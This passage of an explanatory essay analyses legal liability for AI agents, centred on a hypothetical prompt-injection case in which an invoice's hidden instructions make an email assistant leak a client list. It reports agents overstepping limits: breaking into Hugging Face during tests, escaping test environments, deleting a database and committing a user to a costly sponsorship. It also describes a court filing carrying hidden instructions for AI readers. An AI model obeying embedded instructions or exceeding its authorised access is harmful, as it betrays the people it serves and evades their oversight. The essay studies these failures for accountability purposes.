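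Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to an AI system's share of the blame when people can no longer assign it any. They gave each of 199 American mock jurors two of four stories about accidental harm, including one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company offering it, which the paper calls the deployer. They were then told that an AI system isn't a legal person and asked to divide the fault again without it.

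In the first round, 36% of the jurors who passed the attention checks gave the AI some fault in at least one story. One gave it 65% in the deletion story because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". It isn't clear that these jurors thought the AI had a mind. Blaming the AI barely correlated with how much planning ability or feeling people attributed to the AI systems they used themselves, and two thirds of participants rated those systems at zero for both pleasure and pain. Many may have meant that the AI was defective, as a brake can be, although the survey's definition of fault included a lack of care.

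Three jurors show what could happen in the second round. Each had assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

- One moved the AI's entire 15% to the company, which then had 55%.
- Another scaled everyone up in proportion, giving the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%.
- The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company ended with less fault than before the AI was removed.

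Out of 97 such allocations, 71 (73%) moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the user. Most of these jurors only scaled the numbers up. The victim or user gained more fault than scaling alone would give them in 26 of 95 allocations (27%). The numbers are small, and the jurors had no option to blame an outside attacker. Still, the result is awkward for Ferguson's approach, because refusing to blame the tool may shift some of the blame to the person it harmed instead of the company.

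### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a similar pattern in accidents with older machines. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, and had kept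 the reactor running.

The office manager who approves a sixtieth request labelled "Reply to supplier?" is in much the same position as those operators. The engineers at Amazon were too, to some extent, when the company attributed the Kiro outage to "user error". Elish's idea applies only to people whose control was mostly nominal. It doesn't excuse an enthusiast who gave an agent access to a full mailbox and let it run any command, because that person had plenty of real control.

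### Is there a responsibility gap?

If the model can't deserve blame and the people around it couldn't control what it did, perhaps nobody is at fault. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create this "responsibility gap". The maker of an ordinary machine is responsible for how it behaves because the maker can predict it, and an operator who uses it according to the manual takes over that responsibility. A machine that keeps learning follows rules that no programmer wrote and no operator can foresee. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame the maker or the operator for what they could not control, so society would have to give up such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some harms. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

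One common reply is that people can be responsible for using something unpredictable. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can foresee that it may bite a child, even without knowing which one. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap would result from human choices about how to design machines and assign duties, and that people could choose otherwise. Others accept part of the problem. John Danaher described a "retribution gap" in 2016, in which victims want someone to punish but no suitable person exists. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguished four gaps: in blame, in explaining what happened, in public accountability, and in people's sense of their duty to prevent harm.

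Most embedded-instruction cases do not leave the kind of gap in blame that Matthias described. An attacker intended the harm and is guilty even if never identified. The failure is also foreseeable, given the published attack rates and warnings. The application developer who left out a check on recipients and the owner who connected every client file could both have chosen differently.

These cases do involve several people who are each partly responsible and can blame one another. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* recognises this difficulty and adds that a party may even take the blame for a harm it couldn't reasonably have prevented. The gap in explanation that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe also exists here. The firm holds its mail records, the software company knows how it labelled the invoice, and only the developer can examine the model, so the clients may never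 get a full account from anyone.

A gap in blame is more plausible when there is no attacker. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a US Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026 that agents don't act independently of their creators, but that hacking laws are poorly suited to holding those creators responsible. The main federal statute applies only if a person accessed a computer intentionally. If an agent breaks into a company that nobody told it to attack, the break-in may result from someone's carelessness rather than anyone's intent.

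The attack in the invoice case could also have succeeded even though everyone took sensible precautions. The firm might have chosen a resistant model, limited its access and restricted outgoing mail, but the attacker had taken over a real supplier's account. Then only the attacker would deserve blame, as when a burglar gets past a good lock. The clients would still have lost their privacy, and perhaps money. OpenAI's paper proposes that at least one "human entity" should be accountable for every direct harm by an agent that would otherwise go uncompensated. The clients could then claim compensation even if nobody they can reach did anything wrong.

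## When does the law hold the deployer responsible?

The clients in the invoice case would probably complain to the firm first, because they gave it their details, know where to find it, and may never have heard of the companies behind the assistant. They could argue that the assistant's email was the firm's own act (attribution), that the firm was careless in connecting the client list to the assistant (negligence), or that the firm is liable for its assistant as it would be for a clerk (vicarious liability). A few courts and tribunals have decided cases about chatbots and AI summaries, but most of what lawyers say about agents that obey strangers has not been tested in court.

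### Was the email the firm's own act?

The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) summarises the American rules on when one person's acts bind another. It isn't law, but judges often follow it. It describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so a program that malfunctions unexpectedly has the same legal consequences for its user as any other faulty equipment. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, because only a person can be one.

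Similarly, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, a program can make a binding contract for the business that uses it, even if no person looked at the deal. If the invoice had told the assistant to order twenty printers from an innocent shop, the shop could argue that the firm had bought them. The attacker would find it much harder to enforce a contract obtained from the firm by fraud.

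Responsibility is less clear when an agent goes beyond its task. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to contact people but had never seen the sponsorship. Yao thinks the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan the man shared. The organisers would presumably reply that they couldn't see his instructions to the agent.

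The best-known decision on attribution is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

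The case is well known, but its authority is limited because the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The claim was also for negligent misrepresentation, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it didn't decide that a business must pay for every mistake its software makes.

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities" and rejected the defence that users can check the information. The same reasoning would weaken a firm's defence if it blamed its clients for trusting an AI-written email.

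Neither case involved an attacker. The firm would argue that the email was the act of the stranger who sent the invoice, just as it would be a thief's act if he logged in to the office account with a stolen password and emailed out the client list. But the clients probably have the better argument, because nobody impersonated the firm. Its own assistant sent the email, using access the firm had granted, which looks more like an equipment malfunction than a break-in.

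Winning that argument may not be enough, because attribution establishes only who acted, and the act must also have been wrongful. If the brakes of a well-maintained car fail without warning, the driver isn't automatically liable to the person the car hits. Much depends on what the firm promised. If it promised absolute confidentiality, it could have to pay however careful it was, but if it promised only to take reasonable steps to protect clients' details, the clients have to show that it didn't take them.

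### Did the firm take reasonable care?

Clients without a helpful contract would most likely sue for negligence. They would have to show that the firm owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused their loss. In California, according to a California Legislature analysis, people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care or skill in managing their property, except to the extent that the injured people brought the injury on themselves.

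The case would centre on the firm's decision about access. Given the published warnings, a court could easily find the owner careless for ignoring a setting that restricted outgoing mail to known contacts. The firm would have a much better defence if the assistant had no such setting and the software company advertised the assistant as safe.

The attacker's crime wouldn't necessarily excuse the firm. Courts generally hold a careless defendant liable despite someone else's crime when that crime is the very danger the defendant should have guarded against, as in the McDonald's hoax-call case. But the clients would still have to show that the firm's carelessness caused their loss. In the version of the invoice with an inflated late fee, the assistant opened no client file, so giving it broad access to those files, even if careless, didn't cause the overpayment. Courts also limit negligence claims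 for purely financial loss, which might be the only loss that a client whose details leaked could prove.

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk of harm to outsiders. If the firm took every sensible precaution and still lost the list, the clients would have no negligence claim. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, has the opposite worry, that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. Both worries are reasonable. Because prompt injection is foreseeable in general, it is easy to say after a leak that the firm should have done more.

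Yao accepts that this general kind of foreseeability can help establish a duty of care, but argues that it doesn't settle how a court should divide fault among several parties. He proposes using the agent's log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. In the invoice case, the log would show a request about suppliers' messages, then the text of the invoice, then a call to open the client list. A firm without such a log would have trouble proving that it had supervised the assistant at all.

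### Treating the agent as an employee

Vicarious liability would not seem to depend on whether the firm was careful, but an employer has to pay only if an employee has committed a wrong in the course of their work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the rule can apply to an AI agent only if the agent's behaviour can be called tortious (a civil wrong), and only someone with a legal duty can breach one.

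An AI agent has no such duties at present. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. Its draft statement on AI harms is also based on the premise that AI has no legal personality, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Suppose everyone in the invoice case behaved reasonably. The manager made a routine request, the owner followed the available advice, and the assistant, which owes nobody a duty, sent the list. Nobody has then committed a wrong for which the firm could be vicariously liable. Treating the assistant like an employee wouldn't necessarily make the firm liable, because a deceived clerk may not have committed a wrong either. The Scottish judge found that Reilly hadn't breached her duty to her employer by obeying the fraudulent emails.

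A court could treat the agent as if it were a human clerk and ask whether a reasonable clerk would have sent the list. The Institute for Law & AI warns that comparing an AI system's actions to human ones may hide important differences between them. It is also unclear what kind of clerk the court should imagine, because a model often can't tell a supplier's words from the manager's, and a human clerk normally could.

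An employer isn't always liable, even when an employee has clearly done wrong. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who had posted his colleagues' payroll details online because of a grudge, since he had not done it in the course of his job. Yao compares an agent that drifts from its task to an employee on a "frolic", the American legal term for this kind of departure from the job.

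The comparison could help a deployer whose agent did something unrelated to its job. It doesn't fit the email assistant well, though, because the assistant was doing the work the manager had asked for when it mishandled a supplier's message, and an employee's mistakes in assigned work still count as part of the job.

English law can also hold a careful organisation liable under a non-delegable duty, which keeps it responsible for how a job is done even if it gives the job to somebody else. The Taskforce added a discussion of these duties to its final statement, published in August 2026. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the statement lists healthcare as one sector where organisations may remain liable for AI-related harm. A hospital might therefore be liable for an agent that altered a prescription. Ordinary small firms are much less likely to owe their clients such a duty. The statement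 isn't law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

### What California's AB 316 changes

In California, defendants can't answer any of these claims by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars that defence for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing. In the invoice case, this would apply to the company that trained the model, the company that built the assistant and the firm that used it.

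The law doesn't make any of them liable. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", and the clients would still have to prove negligence, breach of contract or some other wrong. Under the law, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, defendants also keep their other defences. They can offer evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the comparative fault of others. Comparative fault allows a court to reduce one party's share because someone else was also to blame.

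AB 316's prohibition on arguing that the AI acted on its own matters less in prompt injection cases, because the firm could argue instead that an attacker told the assistant what to do and that the software company failed to check the recipient. AB 316 allows both arguments. The prohibition would matter more in a case like PocketOS, where there was no attacker. If a car rental business sued PocketOS in California over lost bookings, PocketOS couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had decided to delete the database. It could still try to show that Railway was partly at fault for the token's excessive powers.

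The exception for foreseeability may cause trouble, because arguing that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do is very close to the prohibited argument that the agent did it by itself. Courts will have to decide how much of the prohibited argument defendants can still make in terms of foreseeability. The published attack rates should make it hard for anyone whose agent obeyed an embedded instruction to argue that this was unforeseeable.

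### When nobody intended the break-in

Criminal law has a larger gap. "Hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in," Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*. Justice Department guidance on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal hacking statute, requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that defendants knew the facts that made their access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). OpenAI's staff did not direct their agents to attack Hugging Face, so prosecutors would struggle to prove that the staff had this knowledge.

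Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, illustrated the gap for a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident. The result, he said, would read like an indictment that contained "the defendant's own confession of guilt".

Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents broke into another company's systems could say it didn't know they were capable of it. That is a strong point about carelessness, but it fits the Act less well, because knowing that agents sometimes do this isn't the same as knowing that one of them is doing it now. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not be looking at a charge under the Act as it stands.

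Ohm thought negligence, product liability and consumer protection law might already apply, but expected "a lot of confusing case law" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He urged Congress to consider strict liability, under which a company pays even if nobody proves it was careless, when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. He also suggested letting consumers sue both developers and deployers for losses when an agent commits a cyberattack (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

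Neither proposal would obviously help the clients in the invoice case. Leaking a client list causes no physical injury, and the assistant didn't break into anything, because it used the firm's own credentials. Intent is also much less of a problem in this case, because the attacker meant to get the list, and people can be charged for crimes they commit using software. The firm did not intend the leak, and few people would want to treat its owner as a hacker.

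Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have announced plans for a bill that would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents hack others. But Congress remains divided over whether new rules are needed. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in early December, House Democrats were signalling plans for new regulation while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws.

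A California court may have to consider the question sooner. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under the state's computer-access law. The group wants an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and isn't asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### Has a court ruled on prompt injection?

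One American court has punished a man for hiding instructions to AI systems in a court filing. The man, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group, used white three-point type to tell any AI system that read the document to side with him. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and took away his right to file electronically, according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026). The law firm Harris Beach Murtha called it *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026).

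Fault was easy to decide in that case because the attacker had signed the document. The judge did not need to consider what a deployer should have done, or who should pay for a loss. No decision on who pays for a loss caused by prompt injection appears to have attracted notice by early December 2026, although small claims and settlements often go unreported. Claims that the law already makes the deployer pay, or already excuses it, are therefore predictions about what a court would do.

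### What the FTC can do

Regulators can act before a victim sues. The FTC opened an inquiry into AI companies in late September 2026. In *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms*, Ruberry (2026) describes it as the first major US regulatory action after the reports of rogue agents. Zweifel-Keegan says the inquiry also covers METR, the independent evaluator, and reportedly focuses on safety controls for agents, the handling of consumers' data and incidents in which agents escaped their test environments.

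The FTC's main authority here is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Section 5 doesn't require proof that a company intended harm, so it avoids the main problem with the hacking statute. A practice can be deceptive if a company promises safeguards and doesn't provide them. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must prove a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid. Ferguson, its chair, relied on that requirement when he objected to the action against Rytr, and the agency withdrew its order in 2025.

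Section 5 applies to deployers as well as developers. In 2015, a federal appeal court let the FTC pursue the hotel group Wyndham for poor data security after hackers had stolen its customers' payment details. The court rejected the argument that the FTC couldn't act against the company because criminals had carried out the theft. If the firm in the invoice case holds consumers' details and promised to protect them, the FTC could make a similar argument about the firm's assistant.

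State attorneys general are also looking at whether their consumer protection statutes cover the Hugging Face incident, but MLex (2026) reports that some observers think those statutes are a poor fit because the incident happened during a company's internal tests and involved no commercial product. That objection doesn't apply to an email assistant that a company sells to thousands of small firms.

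### Official guidance in Britain and Singapore

In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, tells businesses they are responsible for an AI agent's conduct "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even when another company designed or supplied the agent. This comparison avoids the difficulties of vicarious liability because consumer law places duties directly on the business, so nobody has to show that the agent itself committed a wrong.

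The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, and the business may also have to compensate customers. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't legally binding. The guidance covers how businesses treat consumers, such as whether they give accurate prices and honour refund rights, and it doesn't discuss attackers. If planted text led a shop's agent to refuse refunds that customers were owed, the shop would probably be responsible under this approach. A leaked client list falls mainly under data protection law, which requires businesses to keep personal data secure.

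Singapore's guidance is closer to the invoice case. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It recommends giving agents only the access they need, and using access controls to block an action in preference to written instructions not to take it. It also recommends requiring a person's approval before irreversible actions, such as sending communications. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Under that rule, if the office manager couldn't open the client list, the assistant shouldn't have been able to open it for the manager.

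The framework sets out good practice and doesn't determine who owes compensation, but a court could use guidance like this as evidence of what a careful deployer does. According to the framework, some risk will always remain, and it is up to each organisation to judge whether it can tolerate that risk, so a leak alone wouldn't show that an organisation had ignored the guidance.

IMDA tells organisations to specify in their contracts who is responsible for security and data protection, and to ask suppliers for features such as logs of tool calls. A small firm usually has to accept whatever terms the software company offers. If a supplier doesn't provide enough control, IMDA suggests finding an alternative or restricting the agent's access to sensitive data. The owner of the small firm could restrict access without anyone's agreement by keeping the client list off the shared drive.

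## When does the law hold the model's developer responsible?

A small firm may not have the money to compensate everyone on its client list, so the clients may also sue the company that built the assistant or the one that trained the model. They could accuse either company of negligence, and could also rely on product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for certain kinds of harm caused by a defective product. In principle, a product liability claim against the developer would depend on whether the model was defective, so the clients wouldn't have to show that anyone there had been careless.

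American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), another influential summary of American law, defines products mainly as tangible goods, but includes other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. That distinction would help the clients, because their complaint is about something the assistant did. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and two of its ten counts are for product liability. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* calls this the most consequential part of the case, since the court may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

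### What would a safer design be?

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a bolt missing from a brake, and the maker is liable however careful it was. Courts usually look for these defects by comparing one item with others from the same production line, and every copy of a model has the same weakness. The clients could argue that a model that sends out the list has departed from its developer's published standard, but they would probably have to argue instead that the design was defective.

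In many states, claimants would then need to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced a foreseeable risk and whose absence made the product not reasonably safe. California law is more favorable to claimants. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), its courts have also accepted proof that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. If the claimant instead shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Few consumers would expect an email assistant to send files to strangers, although a court might consider language models too technical for the consumer-expectations test.

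An alternative design only has to reduce the risk at an acceptable cost, so the developer can't rule one out by showing that every model occasionally obeys hidden instructions. Similarly, a carmaker that leaves out an affordable seat belt can be liable even though no car prevents every death. For a model, the alternative could be different training, a classifier that screens tool results, or the detector that Edelman and colleagues built.

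The lack of a check on recipients would be a better argument against the software company, because that check belongs in the assistant. So would the failure to ask for confirmation, a step included in Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard. Courts would also consider how much usefulness the safer design gives up. CaMeL blocked nearly every attack in several tests but left many ordinary tasks unfinished, so it would be hard to require it for every product.

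### Is a rival's lower failure rate evidence of a defect?

A rival's results can show that a safer design was practical, especially if the rival was selling its model at the same time, for a similar price and for the same kind of work. A more expensive model that came out six months later is much weaker evidence.

The clients must also show that the safer design would probably have stopped this attack. Suppose the firm's model fails at a rate *p* in a fair test and the rival fails at a lower rate *q*. Even if all the rival's failures occur in cases where the firm's model also fails, the rival would resist in the rest of those cases. If we pick one of the attacks that beat the firm's model, the chance that the rival would have resisted it is therefore at least

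1 − *q*/*p*.

In the July tests, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% against Opus 5, so the formula gives at least 90%. With rates of 0.4% and 0.3%, it gives only 25%, and the clients would need other evidence. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so on these assumptions a rival with less than half the failure rate would be enough. Some American courts have used a similar doubling test for statistics in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals.

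The calculation depends on the quality of the test, and published rates may not apply to the firm's set-up. Giving the actual invoice to both models many times, with the same tools and instructions, would be more convincing.

### Would a warning be enough?

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn about a foreseeable risk. Developers have published a lot about prompt injection, so a dispute would mostly be about whether the warnings were specific enough and reached the right people. The model developer normally deals with the software company and may never have heard of the firm. American courts often let a supplier warn a knowledgeable business customer and rely on it to pass the warning on, if that is reasonable. The developer would have a fairly good defence if it had told the software company how often attacks succeed against the model and explained how to label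 outside text, but the software company would not if it then advertised the assistant as safe for a whole mailbox.

The clients would also have to show that a better warning would have changed what the owner did. If the owner had already ignored clear advice about client files, more of it probably wouldn't have helped. But under the Restatement, a maker that can reasonably remove a danger should do so rather than just warn about it.

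As with negligence, the clients may lose because of the type of loss they suffered, even if they prove the rest of their case. American product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage, and generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law. A claim would be much easier to win if the agent had obeyed a stranger and altered a prescription than if it had leaked a list of names.

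### Europe's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It counts software as a product, a question that is unsettled in American courts. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) highlights an explanatory paragraph that treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive also covers software that customers use over the internet, so it would apply even if the model never left the developer's servers.

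A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a rival's lower failure rate can't prove a defect on its own.

One defence protects manufacturers from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It would be of little use against prompt injection claims, because developers discovered the weakness years ago and the defence doesn't cover known defects that nobody can fix. A known weakness in every model could therefore count as a defect in Europe if it makes the product less safe than the public may expect. Courts will have to decide how much safety that is, and published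 failure rates may well lower the public's expectations.

The model would probably count as a component of the email assistant. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, both makers are liable, and an injured person can claim the full amount from either. The component's maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the larger product. The model developer could use this defence if the software company had put the invoice inside the manager's own message without labelling it.

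Under the directive, if a defect and a third party's act together cause harm, the manufacturer still owes the injured person full compensation. This rule is especially relevant to prompt injection, and the directive's explanatory text gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity weakness. The manufacturer can pay less only if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was also at fault.

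Yet the clients in the invoice case would probably get nothing under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A leak doesn't destroy the data, and under the directive's explanatory text, neither a breach of privacy nor purely financial loss is enough on its own. The clients would have to rely on data protection law instead. PocketOS could not have used the directive to claim for its deleted database either. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the rules concern damage to natural persons, which excludes companies.

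Suppose instead that an online photo service buys an agent to answer customers' messages, and an embedded instruction makes it delete a family's holiday pictures. If the agent was defective, the family could claim the cost of recovering the pictures from the agent's manufacturer. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* notes that there may be no material loss if they can recover the data for free. The photo service and the attacker are both third parties in this claim, so the service's carelessness in setting the agent's permissions wouldn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the family.

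The family would still have to prove that there was a defect and that it caused the loss, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the family has shown that a defect is likely. These powers would help the family a great deal when only the developer can examine the model.

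Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the directive in national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Some differences between countries will remain. For example, national law decides whether the family can claim for distress, and states have some freedom to remove the defence for undiscoverable defects. The 1985 rules will continue to apply to older products, which could include an assistant that the firm bought last year. But if the software company has since switched the assistant to a very different model, a claimant could argue that this was a substantial modification and that the new rules apply.

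The EU had also planned a directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on carelessness, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. The directive might have helped people whose details an agent had leaked, among others. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps the withdrawal left.

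### Does the attacker's crime let the developer off?

Where the directive doesn't apply, a developer can argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. American courts call such an event a superseding cause. In *Stahlecker v. Ford Motor Company* (2003), a tyre failed and left a woman stranded in Nebraska, where a man abducted and murdered her. The state's supreme court held that the makers of the car and the tyre were not liable for her death, because the murder was not a foreseeable result of selling a bad tyre. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), by contrast, a federal appeal court held a landlord liable for an attack on a tenant in a hallway, because the landlord knew about earlier crimes in the building and had let security decline.

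The invoice case is closer to the attack in the hallway. Developers train models to resist strangers' instructions because they expect people to plant them, so they would struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable. Foreseeability defeats only the defence about causation, so the clients would still have to prove a defect or carelessness. The developer would have a better argument about more distant harms. If the stranger used an address on the client list to burgle a house months later, a court might well treat the burglary like the murder in Nebraska.

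In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (April 2026), the developer allegedly knew that a particular user was dangerous. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, the claimant says she reported a ChatGPT user to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. Police later arrested the user. Her claims include negligence, design defect and failure to warn. A model developer will seldom have such specific notice of a poisoned invoice, so the clients would have to rely on the developer's general knowledge of these attacks.

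Developers may find some support in Ferguson's 2024 dissent in the Rytr case. He argued that the tool had lawful uses, and that the mere possibility of someone using it for fraud, such as writing fake reviews, shouldn't make it illegal. His view has since prevailed at the FTC, but it concerns the FTC Act and doesn't bind a court hearing a product liability claim.

It is also a poor fit for prompt injection. A Rytr customer who posted fake reviews would be choosing to deceive other people, and arguably the toolmaker shouldn't answer for that choice. In the invoice case, the firm was using its assistant for the job it was sold to do, and the attacker was not a customer of anyone in the chain.

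### Ignored instructions and contract terms

The developer could instead blame the companies that used its model. In the United States, the supplier of a non-defective component is usually not liable for a defective product that someone else builds with it, unless the supplier took a substantial part in the design. This defence would be strong if the software company had ignored the developer's guide to labelling and the missing label caused the leak, but much weaker if the model would have sent the list even with the label.

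A developer can still be liable when a deployer ignores the model's documented limits, because courts expect makers to allow for predictable carelessness. A developer that advises against connecting sensitive files, but promotes its model for office work, can expect many customers to connect them. Under comparative fault, the deployer's carelessness would usually just reduce the developer's share of liability, though it could eliminate that share if the deployer had done something no maker would anticipate.

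Contract terms have more effect between the companies. If the software company agreed to bear the risk of the model's mistakes, or accepted a low limit on what the developer would pay, a court will often enforce the agreement. Courts are less willing to do so after gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. Consumers generally have more protection, and under the European Union's directive a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person.

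The clients never agreed to the developer's terms, so the terms don't take away any claim they have. An indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's liability, doesn't either. If the software company had promised to indemnify the developer, the clients could still sue the developer, which would pay them and then try to recover the money from the software company. If the software company had gone bankrupt, the developer would bear the loss. A small company that relies on an indemnity from a large developer is in a better position, provided the indemnity covers prompt injection and doesn't exclude claims that result from ignoring the developer's guidance.

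### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The agents were part of an internal test, so the case doesn't depend on a contract or a sale. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also considers some of the company's safety claims deceptive.

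A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road. Some states have applied this law to manufacturers. In 2017, a California appeal court largely upheld a ruling that three companies must pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, because they had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court refused to extend nuisance law to a maker of opioid painkillers. California is therefore a relatively promising place to bring a nuisance claim against a model's developer. However, a break-in at a few companies is less obviously a public injury than lead paint in thousands of houses.

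Foreseeability is central to this case too. Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, for the Wall Street Journal, that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack the "predictable result" of OpenAI's culture and one of 80 known incidents. Bonta also rejected the idea that people can shift the blame onto machines. The 80 incidents support foreseeability only if OpenAI knew about enough of them before July.

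OpenAI replied that it has improved safety since the summer. American courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof of earlier carelessness, partly because that would discourage companies from improving. The case is less than three weeks old, and California has yet to prove its allegations. Even if the state wins, the ruling wouldn't decide who pays when a model obeys instructions hidden in an invoice, because nobody outside OpenAI planted an instruction in this case.

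### Proposals in Congress

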